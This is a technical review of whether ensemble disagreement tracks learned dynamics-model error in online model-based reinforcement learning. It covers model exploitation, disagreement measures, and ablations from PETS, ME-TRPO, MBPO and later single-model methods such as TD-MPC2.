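# Ensemble disagreement as an estimate of world-model error in online model-based reinforcement learning

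## Learned dynamics models, planning in imagination and what disagreement measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do. The learned predictor is called a dynamics model, or world model. It is useful because computation can replace much of the trial and error. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) describe a small unicycle robot that learned to race and outperformed a conventional predictive controller after 11 minutes of practice on the real machine.

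Some of a learned dynamics model's predictions are wrong, and an agent that always takes the action with the best predicted outcome will tend to pick actions whose predicted outcomes are better than the real ones. A common defence is to train an ensemble of several dynamics models for the same task and treat the distance between their predictions, called disagreement, as a warning of model error. This assumes that disagreement rises where the models are wrong, including in situations the training data does not cover.

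### The online loop

A state $s_t$ describes the environment at time $t$. For a simulated running robot it might hold the joint angles and velocities. The agent picks an action $a_t$, such as a set of motor torques, and the environment moves to a next state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ and returns a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, such as forward speed. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for picking actions from states. The agent's aim is a policy with a high expected return, the sum of rewards with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ a little below 1:

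$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ the discount weights add up to 100, so people speak of an effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, of 100 steps.

The agent does not know $p$ and has to estimate it. In the plain version that Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, take as their starting point, a neural network $\hat f$ learns to minimise the average one-step error over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded transitions:

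$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left\| \hat f(s_n,a_n) - s'_n \right\|^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of transitions in $\mathcal{D}$, and in the $n$-th of them action $a_n$ led from state $s_n$ to state $s'_n$.

In the online setting, learning runs in a loop. The agent acts in the real environment and adds what happens to $\mathcal{D}$, the model retrains on the larger dataset, and the policy improves using the new model, without further interaction with the real environment. If the agent acts on a false prediction, it records what really happened, and the next model can learn from it. In the offline setting, the data is fixed from the start, so the agent cannot check a doubtful prediction.

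One of the two main ways to use the model inside the loop is to plan with it. At every real time step, the planner proposes many candidate action sequences, runs each through the model from the current state, and adds up the predicted rewards. It executes only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. PETS, the algorithm in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018), works this way.

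The other way to use a learned model is to treat it as a simulator and train a policy in it. The policy acts, the model predicts the next state, and the policy acts again from that prediction. Repeating these steps produces an imagined rollout that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from. Two methods that do this are ME-TRPO, from Kurutach and colleagues, and MBPO, from *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019). MBPO keeps its rollouts short and starts them from states the agent actually visited. A policy trained in imagination may not need the model when it acts, but the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can retain the biases of the imagined experience.

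### Model exploitation

Model exploitation is the choice of actions or policies that score well in the model because the model is wrong about them. It happens because the agent uses the model on inputs that differ from the data the model was trained on. A low one-step error on $\mathcal{D}$, or on held-out data from the same source, shows only that the model is accurate on the states and actions that earlier policies visited, and policy improvement moves the agent away from these. Kurutach and colleagues stress that regularisation and cross-validation, the standard cures for overfitting, are not enough, because they help the model generalise only to more data of the same kind, while the optimiser moves towards regions where data is scarce.

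Choosing the plan with the highest estimated return also favors overestimates. Suppose a planner compares a thousand action sequences that would all return 10, and the model's estimates scatter around 10 with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 13.2, and the agent will carry out that plan. Where the model is less accurate, the estimates scatter more widely and the expected overestimate is larger.

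The best-known case is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). They trained a model of a Doom scenario, in which the player dodges fireballs, on 10,000 rollouts of a random policy, and then trained a controller entirely inside the model. In early experiments, the controller learned to move so that the modelled monsters never fired, or so that half-formed fireballs went out. A temperature setting controls how random the model's predictions are. At a temperature of 0.10, the controller survived an average of 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 time steps in the model, but 193 in the real game, where a random policy averaged 210. At 1.15, it survived 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. The monsters in the 0.10 model failed to shoot no matter what the controller did, so it could get a near-perfect score there without any clever search.

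*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) is a more recent and more direct example of the shift in data. Kieto trained a policy for a ten-hero battle-arena game using only imagined play for the policy updates. An early version of the model predicted the right number of tower falls on its own training data, but 1.79 times the actual number on 100 real games of the final policy. This error favoured the policy, since a team wins by destroying towers. Retraining the model on the policy's own games brought its prediction to within 16% of the actual number. In runs where real performance collapsed, imagined reward correlated only weakly with real wins (0.23), while kills in the real game correlated strongly with them (0.84). Besides retraining, the stable runs needed a penalty that kept the policy near the best version so far.

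Janner and colleagues put the gap between imagined and real return into a bound, $\eta(\pi) \ge \hat\eta(\pi) - C$, where $\hat\eta$ is the return in the model and

$$C = \frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_m$ the model's one-step error on the data and $\epsilon_\pi$ the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data. The bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, a one-step error of 0.01 and no change of policy, $C$ is 198, while the highest possible return is 100. So Janner and colleagues also trained a model on one policy's data, kept optimising the policy, and measured the model's error on each new version. The error grew as the policy moved away, but more slowly when the model had been trained on more data. Distance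 from the data therefore predicts error poorly unless one also knows how well the model generalises.

A stricter definition appears in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). A model is exploitable if there are two policies that it ranks one way and the real environment ranks the other way. For finite sets of states and actions, the paper proves that once the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies there is no harmless middle ground: if the model's ranking differs from the true one at all (and neither rates every policy the same), some pair is reversed. A tiny reversal counts, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. The paper therefore also asks when every reversal must be smaller than some tolerance $\varepsilon$, and finds that this holds up to an effective horizon of

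$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

where $\delta$ is the worst one-step error over all states and actions, as a difference in probability, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. For $\varepsilon = 1$ this reduces to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. An agent with an effective horizon of 100 steps, which wants no reversal larger than 1% of the maximum return, would need $\delta$ to be about 0.0001 or less everywhere. No one can expect a neural network to meet that far from its data, which is why a local signal of error would be so useful.

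An agent that scores outcomes in imagination can be unsafe because it can prefer a plan that is good only according to its model. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and selects it. Such a plan is dangerous even if the reward function is exactly what the designers wanted and the model is accurate on average. Kieto found that ordinary internal statistics can look normal throughout. Kieto tracked statistics including imagined reward, deaths and the randomness of the policy, but not the disagreement between several models.

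### Two kinds of uncertainty, and why ensembles disagree

A prediction has aleatoric uncertainty when the environment itself is random. For example, a robot's foot may slip on gravel or hold, and more data won't settle which. If the robot has never stepped on gravel, its predictions there also have epistemic uncertainty, because the data doesn't determine the dynamics. More data would remove this second kind, which is the part an estimate of model error has to isolate. Chua and colleagues note that an exploring agent that confuses the two may seek out pure noise as if it could learn from it.

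A single network can represent aleatoric uncertainty if it outputs a distribution over next states, usually a Gaussian with mean $\mu(s,a)$ and covariance $\Sigma(s,a)$, and is trained to maximize the likelihood of the observed transitions. The predicted variance need not grow on unfamiliar inputs, because it is fitted only where there is data. Chua and colleagues warn that its values elsewhere are arbitrary.

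The usual answer is a probabilistic ensemble, whose members each output such a distribution. The idea comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), which trains several networks independently (five by default) and averages their predicted distributions. Each network starts from its own random initial weights and trains on the full data set in its own random order. Giving each network a bootstrap sample instead, drawn at random with replacement, made results worse in the paper's experiments, since such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points. In reinforcement learning, PETS and MBPO use bootstrap samples, while ME-TRPO varies only the initial weights and the data order. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) found random initial weights alone sufficient for its three-member ensemble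 in a small discrete environment.

Ensemble members agree near the data because training fits them all to the same observed outcomes. Away from the data, no outcomes constrain their predictions, so how each network extrapolates depends on its initial weights and the path that training took. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues illustrated this with 20 noisy points from the curve $y = x^3$. Combining networks improved the uncertainty estimate most at inputs far from the points.

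That argument explains why ensemble members can diverge off-distribution, but it does not guarantee that they will. No term in the training loss rewards divergence. The members normally share an architecture, a training method and most of their data, so they may all make the same extrapolation error, which disagreement cannot detect.

### Three measures of disagreement

Take an ensemble of $K$ members, where member $i$ predicts a Gaussian $p_i$ with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$ for a given state and action, and write $\bar\mu$ for the average of the means. The simplest measure is the variance of the means:

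$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left\|\mu_i - \bar\mu\right\|^2$$

Another is the largest distance between any two members, which Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use to mark state-action pairs as known or unknown:

$$M = \max_{i,j} \left\|\mu_i - \mu_j\right\|$$

Suppose five members predict a robot's next forward speed as 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0 metres per second. The average is 1.2. The squared deviations are 0.16, 0.04, 0.04, 0 and 0.64, which sum to 0.88, so $V = 0.88/5 = 0.176$, or a standard deviation of about 0.42. The largest distance between two predictions is $M = 2.0 - 0.8 = 1.2$. The prediction of 2.0 accounts for most of $V$ and sets the upper end of $M$. If the robot's true next speed is 1.2, the average is exactly right. If the true speed is 0.2, the average is off by 1.0 and every member is too high. $V$ and $M$ are the same in both cases because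 neither formula uses the true speed.

Both measures ignore the spread that each member predicts. A divergence between the predicted distributions takes it into account. One version, from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between each member and the ensemble's mixture:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{K} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_i \,\middle\|\, \bar p\right), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j$$

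This has no closed form for Gaussians. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with the geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence, averaged over pairs of members. This variant compares two Gaussians with a third that lies between them, and is quick to compute. In one dimension, if two members predict the same variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $(\mu_i - \mu_j)^2 / (8\sigma^2)$. Two members whose means are 1 apart then score 0.125 if each predicts a standard deviation of 1, and 12.5 if each predicts 0.1. The same gap between means therefore counts for more when the members predict less noise. The drawback is that the score now depends on the predicted variances, which are unreliable off-distribution.

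Some papers instead report the variance of the whole mixture and call it ensemble variance. In one dimension it equals the average of the members' predicted variances plus $V$. If the five members above each predicted a variance of 0.25, the total would be $0.25 + 0.176 = 0.426$, most of it aleatoric. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare this quantity with several others, including the largest variance any single member predicts, which does not measure disagreement. A result about "ensemble uncertainty" may therefore concern something other than $V$, $M$ or $U$.

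### What it means for disagreement to track error

The question whether disagreement tracks model error runs several questions together, and an ensemble can do well on one and badly on another.

Disagreement ranks inputs well if it is larger where the error is larger, and it is well calibrated if its size matches the size of the error. If the errors at three inputs are 0.1, 1 and 10 and the disagreements are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the ranking is perfect but the calibration is very poor. Lu and colleagues report Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the values, and Pearson's, which measures how close the relation is to a straight line. Neither fully tests calibration, since both stay the same if every disagreement is multiplied by ten. Calibration matters less for an agent that explores by seeking out disagreement, as in Plan2Explore, because it can rely largely on ranking.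 An algorithm that subtracts disagreement from the reward also needs a sensible scale, and one that cuts off rollouts at a fixed threshold needs a given level of disagreement to correspond to roughly the same error everywhere.

One-step error is the error of a single prediction from a real state, while rollout error accumulates over many steps as the model takes its own predictions as input. If each step multiplies an existing error by 1.05, an error of 0.01 grows to about 0.11 after 50 steps, even if the model adds no new error. In their 2026 overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues distinguish two ways a rollout can fail. It can leave the region that the data covers, or it can stay inside that region while small errors accumulate. Disagreement at each step might reveal the first kind of failure but stay low throughout the second. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) describes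 a way to measure disagreement over whole rollouts, by computing the variance between trajectories sampled from different ensemble members.

Experiments also differ in how they measure error. Kieto starts the model and the real game from the same state, gives both the same actions and compares them 200 ticks later, which measures rollout error. Lu and colleagues instead load each imagined state and action into the simulator and compare the next states. This measures the error of a single step from an imagined state, which may already be far from any state the real system would have reached.

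The source of the unfamiliar inputs also matters. Lu and colleagues test their measures on data that other policies collected in the same environment. They also test them on rollouts from policies trained in the model without any penalty, keeping the five whose returns the model overestimated most. The rollouts are the harder and more relevant test, because an optimiser has already searched for model errors that raise the predicted return.

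Finally, a prediction can fail on a familiar input because the environment has changed. For example, if a motor weakens after training, a familiar action in a familiar state can have a new outcome, but the ensemble members will all still predict the old one. Disagreement depends only on the input and the trained members, so the weak motor cannot affect it until the robot moves into unfamiliar states or the members train on data collected after the change.

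## Evidence from algorithm ablations: PETS, ME-TRPO and MBPO

The papers that introduced PETS, ME-TRPO and MBPO report ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of an algorithm to measure its contribution. These ablations give indirect evidence that ensemble disagreement indicates model error. All three algorithms use ensembles, but they average over the members or choose among them at random. None of them computes a disagreement score such as $V$, $M$ or $U$ and gives it to the planner or the policy. The ablations also measure returns in the real environment, which can rise for many reasons.

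### ME-TRPO: training a policy in several models at once

Kurutach and colleagues tested ME-TRPO on six simulated robots, with a known reward function and episodes of 100 or 200 time steps. As in most of this literature, the "real" environment is itself a physics simulator, MuJoCo. Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. The current policy, with some random noise added, collects 3,000 time steps of real data (6,000 for the Humanoid robot).
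2. The ensemble members, which differ only in initial weights and batch order, retrain on all the data so far.
3. The policy trains on imagined rollouts. At each step of a rollout, the algorithm picks a member at random and takes its prediction as the next state. The updates use trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy.
4. After every five updates, the algorithm estimates the policy's return in each of the $K$ members separately and computes the fraction of members in which the policy has improved:

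$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat\eta_k(\pi_{\text{new}}) > \hat\eta_k(\pi_{\text{old}})\right]$$

Here $\hat\eta_k(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in member $k$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Policy training continues while the fraction is above 70%, so with five members the inequality must hold for at least four. If the policy keeps failing this test for 25 updates, training stops and the agent collects more data from the real environment.

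ME-TRPO matched leading model-free algorithms, which learn without a dynamics model, with about a hundredth as much real data. To test the ensemble's contribution, Kurutach and colleagues ran the algorithm with a single model on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. In each round, the predicted return rose during policy training while the real return fell, which is model exploitation. They also compared ensembles of 1, 5, 10 and 20 models. Returns kept improving as the ensemble grew, most noticeably on Half Cheetah and Ant, whose dynamics are harder to learn. Ensemble size affects both the rollouts and the stopping test, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

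In another experiment, Kurutach and colleagues used five members and varied only how the rollouts turned their predictions into one next state. Taking the mean or the median did not prevent overfitting, and performance on Half Cheetah fell in the later rounds. Using one randomly chosen member for a whole episode also allowed the policy to overfit. Choosing a new member at random for every step was the most robust method across environments. They conclude that the policy has to train on something that reflects the models' uncertainty.

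This is the most informative ablation in the three papers, because the mean and the random choice use the same size of ensemble and the same training method. They differ in whether the differences between members reach the imagined rollouts. Suppose again that five members predict a robot's next forward speed as 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0 metres per second. With the mean, every rollout continues from 1.2. With random choice, a fifth of the rollouts continue from 0.8 and a fifth from 2.0, and the policy is trained on both. If the reward is forward speed, the expected reward for this step is 1.2 either way, so random choice does not directly penalise disagreement. It lowers the predicted return only if some of the scattered states lead to worse outcomes later, for example if the robot trips at 2.0 metres per second. If 2.0 is an error in the policy's favour, a fifth of the rollouts still include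 the inflated reward.

The stopping test comes closest to using disagreement explicitly, since it depends on whether the members agree that a policy has improved. The test is coarse because a tiny predicted improvement counts as much as a large one. If all members share an error that makes a bad policy look like an improvement, the policy passes in every member.

Kurutach and colleagues also tried replacing the ensemble test with the policy's return in the real environment. This checks whether the policy has improved at least as accurately as any learned test, but it did not give the best results. The criterion was too cautious and limited exploration, so the dynamics models had poorer training data. The ensemble test performed well across environments, as did stopping after a fixed number of updates when that number was well tuned. The real-return result makes it harder to treat an agent's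 return as a measure of error detection, because the agent did worse with the more accurate test.

### PETS: planning with particles

PETS has no policy network. It trains five networks, each on its own bootstrap sample, and each outputs a Gaussian distribution over the change in state. Far from the data, the predicted variances sometimes collapsed to zero or exploded, so Chua and colleagues keep them within the range they took on the training data. At every real time step the algorithm then plans as follows:

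1. It draws a set of candidate action sequences from a probability distribution over sequences.
2. For each candidate, it makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each particle to an ensemble member.
3. It moves each particle forward by drawing a next state from the Gaussian that the particle's member predicts, and repeats this up to the planning horizon.
4. It scores the candidate by the total reward, averaged over the 20 particles.
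5. It shifts the distribution towards the best-scoring candidates and starts again from the first step. This search procedure is the cross-entropy method. In a test on Half Cheetah with the true dynamics in place of a model, it did far better than an equal number of purely random candidates.
6. After a few repetitions, it executes only the first action of the best sequence and plans afresh.

PETS has two rules for assigning particles to ensemble members. Under TS1, each particle gets a new random member at every step, much as in ME-TRPO. Under TS-infinity, a particle keeps the same member for the whole plan, because the real dynamics, though unknown, do not change from one step to the next.

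TS-infinity also makes it possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The variance among particles that share a member is aleatoric, and the variance between the averages of the five groups is epistemic and measures disagreement. PETS does not use the epistemic variance. Suppose the five groups earn average rewards of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 under one plan, and exactly 50 each under another. Both plans score 50, so the planner ranks them equally even though the groups disagree about the first. Chua and colleagues mention that the epistemic variance would be useful for directing exploration but leave this to future work. Kurutach and colleagues do the same with a similar suggestion.

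The spread of the particles does affect the choice of plan indirectly. On Half Cheetah, deterministic methods did badly when the planning horizon was too long, while methods that propagated uncertainty were robust. Chua and colleagues explain that the particles drift apart over time, so rewards in the distant future depend less on which actions the planner picks, and the planner in effect ignores the part of the future it cannot predict. But particles also drift apart when the model correctly predicts noise in the environment, so this effect is not specific to ensemble disagreement.

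PETS reached the final performance of PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, in fewer than 100 trials on each of four tasks. On Half Cheetah it needed an eighth as much data as soft actor-critic (SAC), another model-free algorithm, and 1/125 as much as PPO. The learning curves behind these comparisons show the highest reward so far in each run, averaged over ten runs. A run that collapsed after one good trial would therefore look the same as a run that stayed good, and one would expect model exploitation to cause such collapses.

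The ablation compares four types of model, combined with several ways of propagating uncertainty. Chua and colleagues rank the model types by performance like this:

| Rank | Model type | Several members? | Predicts noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probabilistic ensemble | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Single probabilistic network | No | Yes |
| 3 | Ensemble of deterministic networks | Yes | No |
| 4 | Single deterministic network | No | No |

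The probabilistic ensemble was best on every task except cart-pole, the simplest of the four, and Chua and colleagues describe the single probabilistic network and the deterministic ensemble as close seconds. The single probabilistic network did at least as well overall as the deterministic ensemble, even though a single network has no ensemble disagreement. Much of the advantage of PETS over earlier methods with deterministic networks therefore came from predicting a distribution, which a single network can do. Using an ensemble of probabilistic networks instead of one usually improved performance, but by less than a comparison between the probabilistic ensemble and a single deterministic network would suggest.

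The method of propagating uncertainty affected performance less than the type of model did. The simplest method carries forward only the expected next state and discards the spread, and the more elaborate methods seemed to offer only minor improvements over it. If the ensemble helped mainly because disagreement spread the particles out, discarding that spread should have hurt performance more. Most of the benefit seems to have come from a better average prediction.

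This seems to conflict with the ME-TRPO result, where using the mean prediction did not prevent overfitting. A plausible explanation, which neither paper tests, is that ME-TRPO optimises more against its models. Its policy takes many gradient steps against the same models, which gives it more opportunity to find errors that remain after averaging. PETS searches a limited number of action sequences and starts again at every real time step.

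### MBPO: short rollouts from real states

After each real time step, MBPO picks 400 of the agent's recorded states at random and runs the current policy in the model for $k$ steps from each. Janner and colleagues call these branched rollouts. A randomly chosen member of an ensemble of seven probabilistic models predicts each step. SAC then updates the policy on the model-generated data, with 20 to 40 updates for every real step, more than model-free algorithms can usually sustain.

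To decide how long the rollouts should be, Janner and colleagues derived a lower bound on the real return, which simplifies to:

$$\eta(\pi) \ge \eta^{\text{branch}}(\pi) - \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi + 2\epsilon_\pi + k\,(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi)\right]$$

Here $\eta^{\text{branch}}$ is the return of a process that follows the old policy in the real environment and, at some point, switches to the new policy in the model for $k$ steps. As before, $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error on the data and $\epsilon_\pi$ is the change in policy. The first term in the brackets accounts for the loss in return from starting rollouts in states that the old policy reached, and it shrinks as the rollouts get longer. The second term also comes from the change in policy but does not depend on $k$. The third comes from model errors that accumulate over the rollout,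 so it grows with $k$.

The guarantee is strongest at $k=0$, where the model is not used at all. When $k$ increases by one, the first term falls by $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$, while the third rises by $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$. Since $\gamma^k$ is at most 1, the rise is at least twice the fall. This is true even for a model with no error on its data, because of the $2\epsilon_\pi$ in the third term. The derivation assumes nothing about how well the model generalises, so it has to allow for the worst effect a change of policy could have.

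Neural networks generalise better than that, as the measurements by Janner and colleagues showed. They therefore replaced the worst case with $\epsilon_{m'}$, the model's error on the states that the new policy visits:

$$\eta(\pi) \ge \eta^{\text{branch}}(\pi) - \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi + k\,\epsilon_{m'}\right]$$

Another step is now worth taking as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ is larger than $\epsilon_{m'}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a policy change of 0.1, the best rollout length is 69 steps if the model error is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is above 0.1. The bound is too loose for these lengths to be taken literally. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, but the amount subtracted in the bound at a model error of 0.05 is about 1,690 for 69 steps and 2,000 for $k=0$. In their published reply to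 the NeurIPS reviewers, Janner and colleagues defend their original bound by saying that it is nearly tight in some environments. Their example is a branching tree, where a single different action separates two trajectories permanently.

The relevant quantity is $\epsilon_{m'}$, the true error on the new policy's states, which Janner and colleagues approximate from their measurements of how fast error grows. Neither bound includes ensemble disagreement. If disagreement tracked error, an ensemble could estimate this error for each state. MBPO uses the same rollout length for every state, but later algorithms use measured disagreement to cut rollouts short.

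The MBPO experiments support short rollouts. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but keeping them at 1 step preserved much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet the policy learned less well from them than from shorter ones. At 500 steps, the rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, MBPO reached after 300,000 real steps the performance that SAC reached after 3 million. SAC with a similar number of updates and no model learned only slightly faster than usual, so MBPO's large number of updates probably explains little of this difference.

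Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation, which would make imagined returns higher than real ones. For a trained policy on Hopper, the two were highly correlated, and across all the environments the imagined returns tended to be lower. Janner and colleagues attribute this to the short rollouts, which is plausible, but the test included no single-model comparison, so it can't separate the effect of short rollouts from that of the ensemble. They fixed the ensemble at seven members and report no test of other sizes.

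In the MBPO reviews that NeurIPS (2019) posted, one reviewer asked how much the type of probabilistic model mattered, and another asked whether SAC with an ensemble of models would do as well as MBPO. In their reply, Janner and colleagues answer the second question with the 500-step experiment, which is essentially ME-TRPO with SAC in place of TRPO. Because it failed, they conclude that truncated rollouts are "a primary source" of MBPO's lead over ME-TRPO. They add that ME-TRPO's published results come from shortened tasks, and that it does poorly on the full 1,000-step version of Half Cheetah. The 500-step rollouts also used seven ensemble members and chose one at random at every step, so any protection the ensemble gave was not enough at that length. Janner and colleagues did not run an experiment to answer the first question, about the type of model.

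### Why good returns are indirect evidence

An ensemble could raise returns in all three algorithms even if its disagreement were unrelated to its error, with members differing by about the same amount everywhere. Averaging would reduce overestimation because the members' separate errors partly cancel. Switching between members would add noise to the imagined rollouts, which tends to make the trained policy less fragile. In the online loop, the agent would still act on its remaining false predictions and collect the data that corrects them.

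Disagreement could also track error closely without improving returns, because the algorithm ignores it. PETS ignores disagreement when it gives the same score to a plan that the members agree on and one that they don't. Similarly, in ME-TRPO's test with the real return, an almost perfect check on the policy made learning worse by restricting exploration. Comparing returns with and without an ensemble is therefore weak evidence about ranking or calibration, whether or not the ensemble improves returns.

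The ME-TRPO sampling experiment is a partial exception. Using the prediction of a randomly chosen member worked better than using the members' mean, so including the spread between members in the rollouts helped. But Kurutach and colleagues did not test noise of the same size that was unrelated to the members' differences, so we can't tell whether the spread helped because it was larger where the models were wrong or whether any noise would have worked as well.

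### Single models that match an ensemble

Ensembles also take a lot of computation. Most of ME-TRPO's running time went on training the dynamics models, and a run on Ant took about four and a half days on one GPU. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to ask whether a single model would be enough.

*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) begins with a comparison that the MBPO paper lacks. It runs MBPO on Humanoid with four types of model: one deterministic network, one probabilistic network, an ensemble of seven deterministic networks and an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks. The probabilistic ensemble performed much better than the other three, and the paper reports a similar pattern in the other environments. So the ensemble matters in MBPO as published, but the paper disputes the reason why.

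Its explanation concerns the value function $V(s)$, a network that estimates the return the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. MBPO uses predicted next states mainly to train this function, so an error in a predicted state does harm to the extent that it changes the estimated value. The paper measures this with the value-aware model error:

$$\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[\left(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\,V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim\hat p}\,V(\hat s')\right)^2\right]$$

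Here $p$ is the real environment and $\hat p$ is the model. The resulting error in value depends on the value function's Lipschitz constant $L$, the most its output can change per unit change in its input. If a deterministic prediction is off by 0.1, its value can be off by as much as 100 when $L$ is 1,000, but by no more than 1 when $L$ is 10.

On Humanoid, the single deterministic network and the probabilistic ensemble had similar mean squared errors, but the value function trained on the ensemble's predictions had a much smaller Lipschitz constant and a much smaller value-aware error. The paper's hypothesis is that the ensemble acts as a source of noise. Its members' predictions differ, and each member adds its own predicted noise, so the value function trains on a range of nearby next states instead of a single one. This flattens the value function near the prediction. If so, the ensemble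 improves the policy without predicting the next state more accurately or being used to detect errors.

The paper supports this with a bound on the final loss of performance. Given enough data, the contribution of model error to this bound is proportional to $\epsilon^2L^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the prediction error. But a value function that is too flat cannot represent the true values. On a simple pendulum task, the agent did best with Lipschitz limits between about 1,000 and 4,000.

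If smoothing explains the ensemble's benefit, a single model with a smoothed value function should do as well. The paper tries two ways of smoothing. Spectral normalisation limits the value network's Lipschitz constant everywhere by restricting its weights. Robust regularisation acts locally, by finding the small change in a state that alters the value most and penalising the resulting difference in value. With robust regularisation, MBPO with one deterministic network matched or beat the probabilistic ensemble on all five tasks. On Humanoid it reached the same final performance with about 60% of the steps in the real environment. Training on Walker for 200,000 steps took 45 hours, compared with 60 for the ensemble and 30 for a single deterministic network without regularisation. Spectral normalisation gave little improvement on the three harder tasks.

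This is good evidence that online agents can get high returns without an ensemble of dynamics models, but weaker evidence that smoothing is all an ensemble does. The main comparison is between a regularised single model and an ensemble without the regulariser, and the two could perform similarly for different reasons. In one of the paper's tests, on Walker, replacing the regulariser's most harmful perturbations with random ones left the agent only slightly better than with no regularisation, so plain noise was not enough there. Noise from an ensemble is larger where its members disagree, and the paper suggests that smoothing matters most where the model is uncertain. Disagreement may therefore have helped by adding more noise where smoothing mattered most, but the experiments don't isolate that effect.

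The paper acknowledges that existing methods for estimating uncertainty from an ensemble don't apply to a single model, because there is no disagreement to measure. This may not matter for an agent that needs only a high average return, but one that has to recognise a doubtful prediction before acting on it needs another estimate of uncertainty.

Results from the offline setting raise a similar challenge, even though one would expect warnings of error to matter more there. In *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning*, Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) got better performance on D4RL, a standard collection of offline tasks, from one well-calibrated model than from ensembles. Their model is autoregressive, meaning it predicts the components of the next state one at a time, each conditioned on the previous ones, so it can represent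 dependencies between components that the usual Gaussian with a diagonal covariance leaves out. Their result suggests that ensembles help partly by compensating for a poor model of the next-state distribution.

### What leading online methods use now

By 2025 the strongest general methods for continuous control had largely moved away from ensembles of dynamics models. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) describes Dreamer and TD-MPC as the two dominant families. DreamerV3 trains a policy on rollouts from one generative world model. TD-MPC2 plans at every step, predicting about 9,200 latent states per action, and outperforms DreamerV3 on average across a suite of 104 tasks. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents of the mid-2020s, but notes that robustness and reliability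 in deployment remain open problems. *Dream-MPC* (2026) uses DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and BMPC, a 2025 extension of TD-MPC2, as its state-of-the-art baselines.

BMPC has a single dynamics model but an ensemble of value networks. The networks all evaluate the same predicted state, so their disagreement is about how good that state is. If the dynamics model predicts a clear path where there is an obstacle, every value network evaluates the clear path.

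The training method may partly explain why one dynamics model is enough. In the TD-MPC family, the reward and value networks train on latent states predicted by the dynamics model, and their targets are the real rewards and the values of the states that actually followed. The networks can therefore learn to compensate for the model's consistent errors, which then do little harm. This compensation is not guaranteed for plans that lead to states unlike those in the training data.

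Ensembles are still used. In their 2026 overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues call the probabilistic ensemble a particularly successful architecture and describe choosing a random member at each step as the usual way to produce rollouts from it. In *EfficientTDMPC*, Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) put an ensemble of dynamics models back into BMPC. The ensemble members start from different weights and train on the same trajectories, and the reward and value networks train on the predictions of all members. When the agent plans, it rolls out each action sequence separately in each member, as PETS does under TS-infinity, and averages the estimated returns across members and across different rollout lengths.

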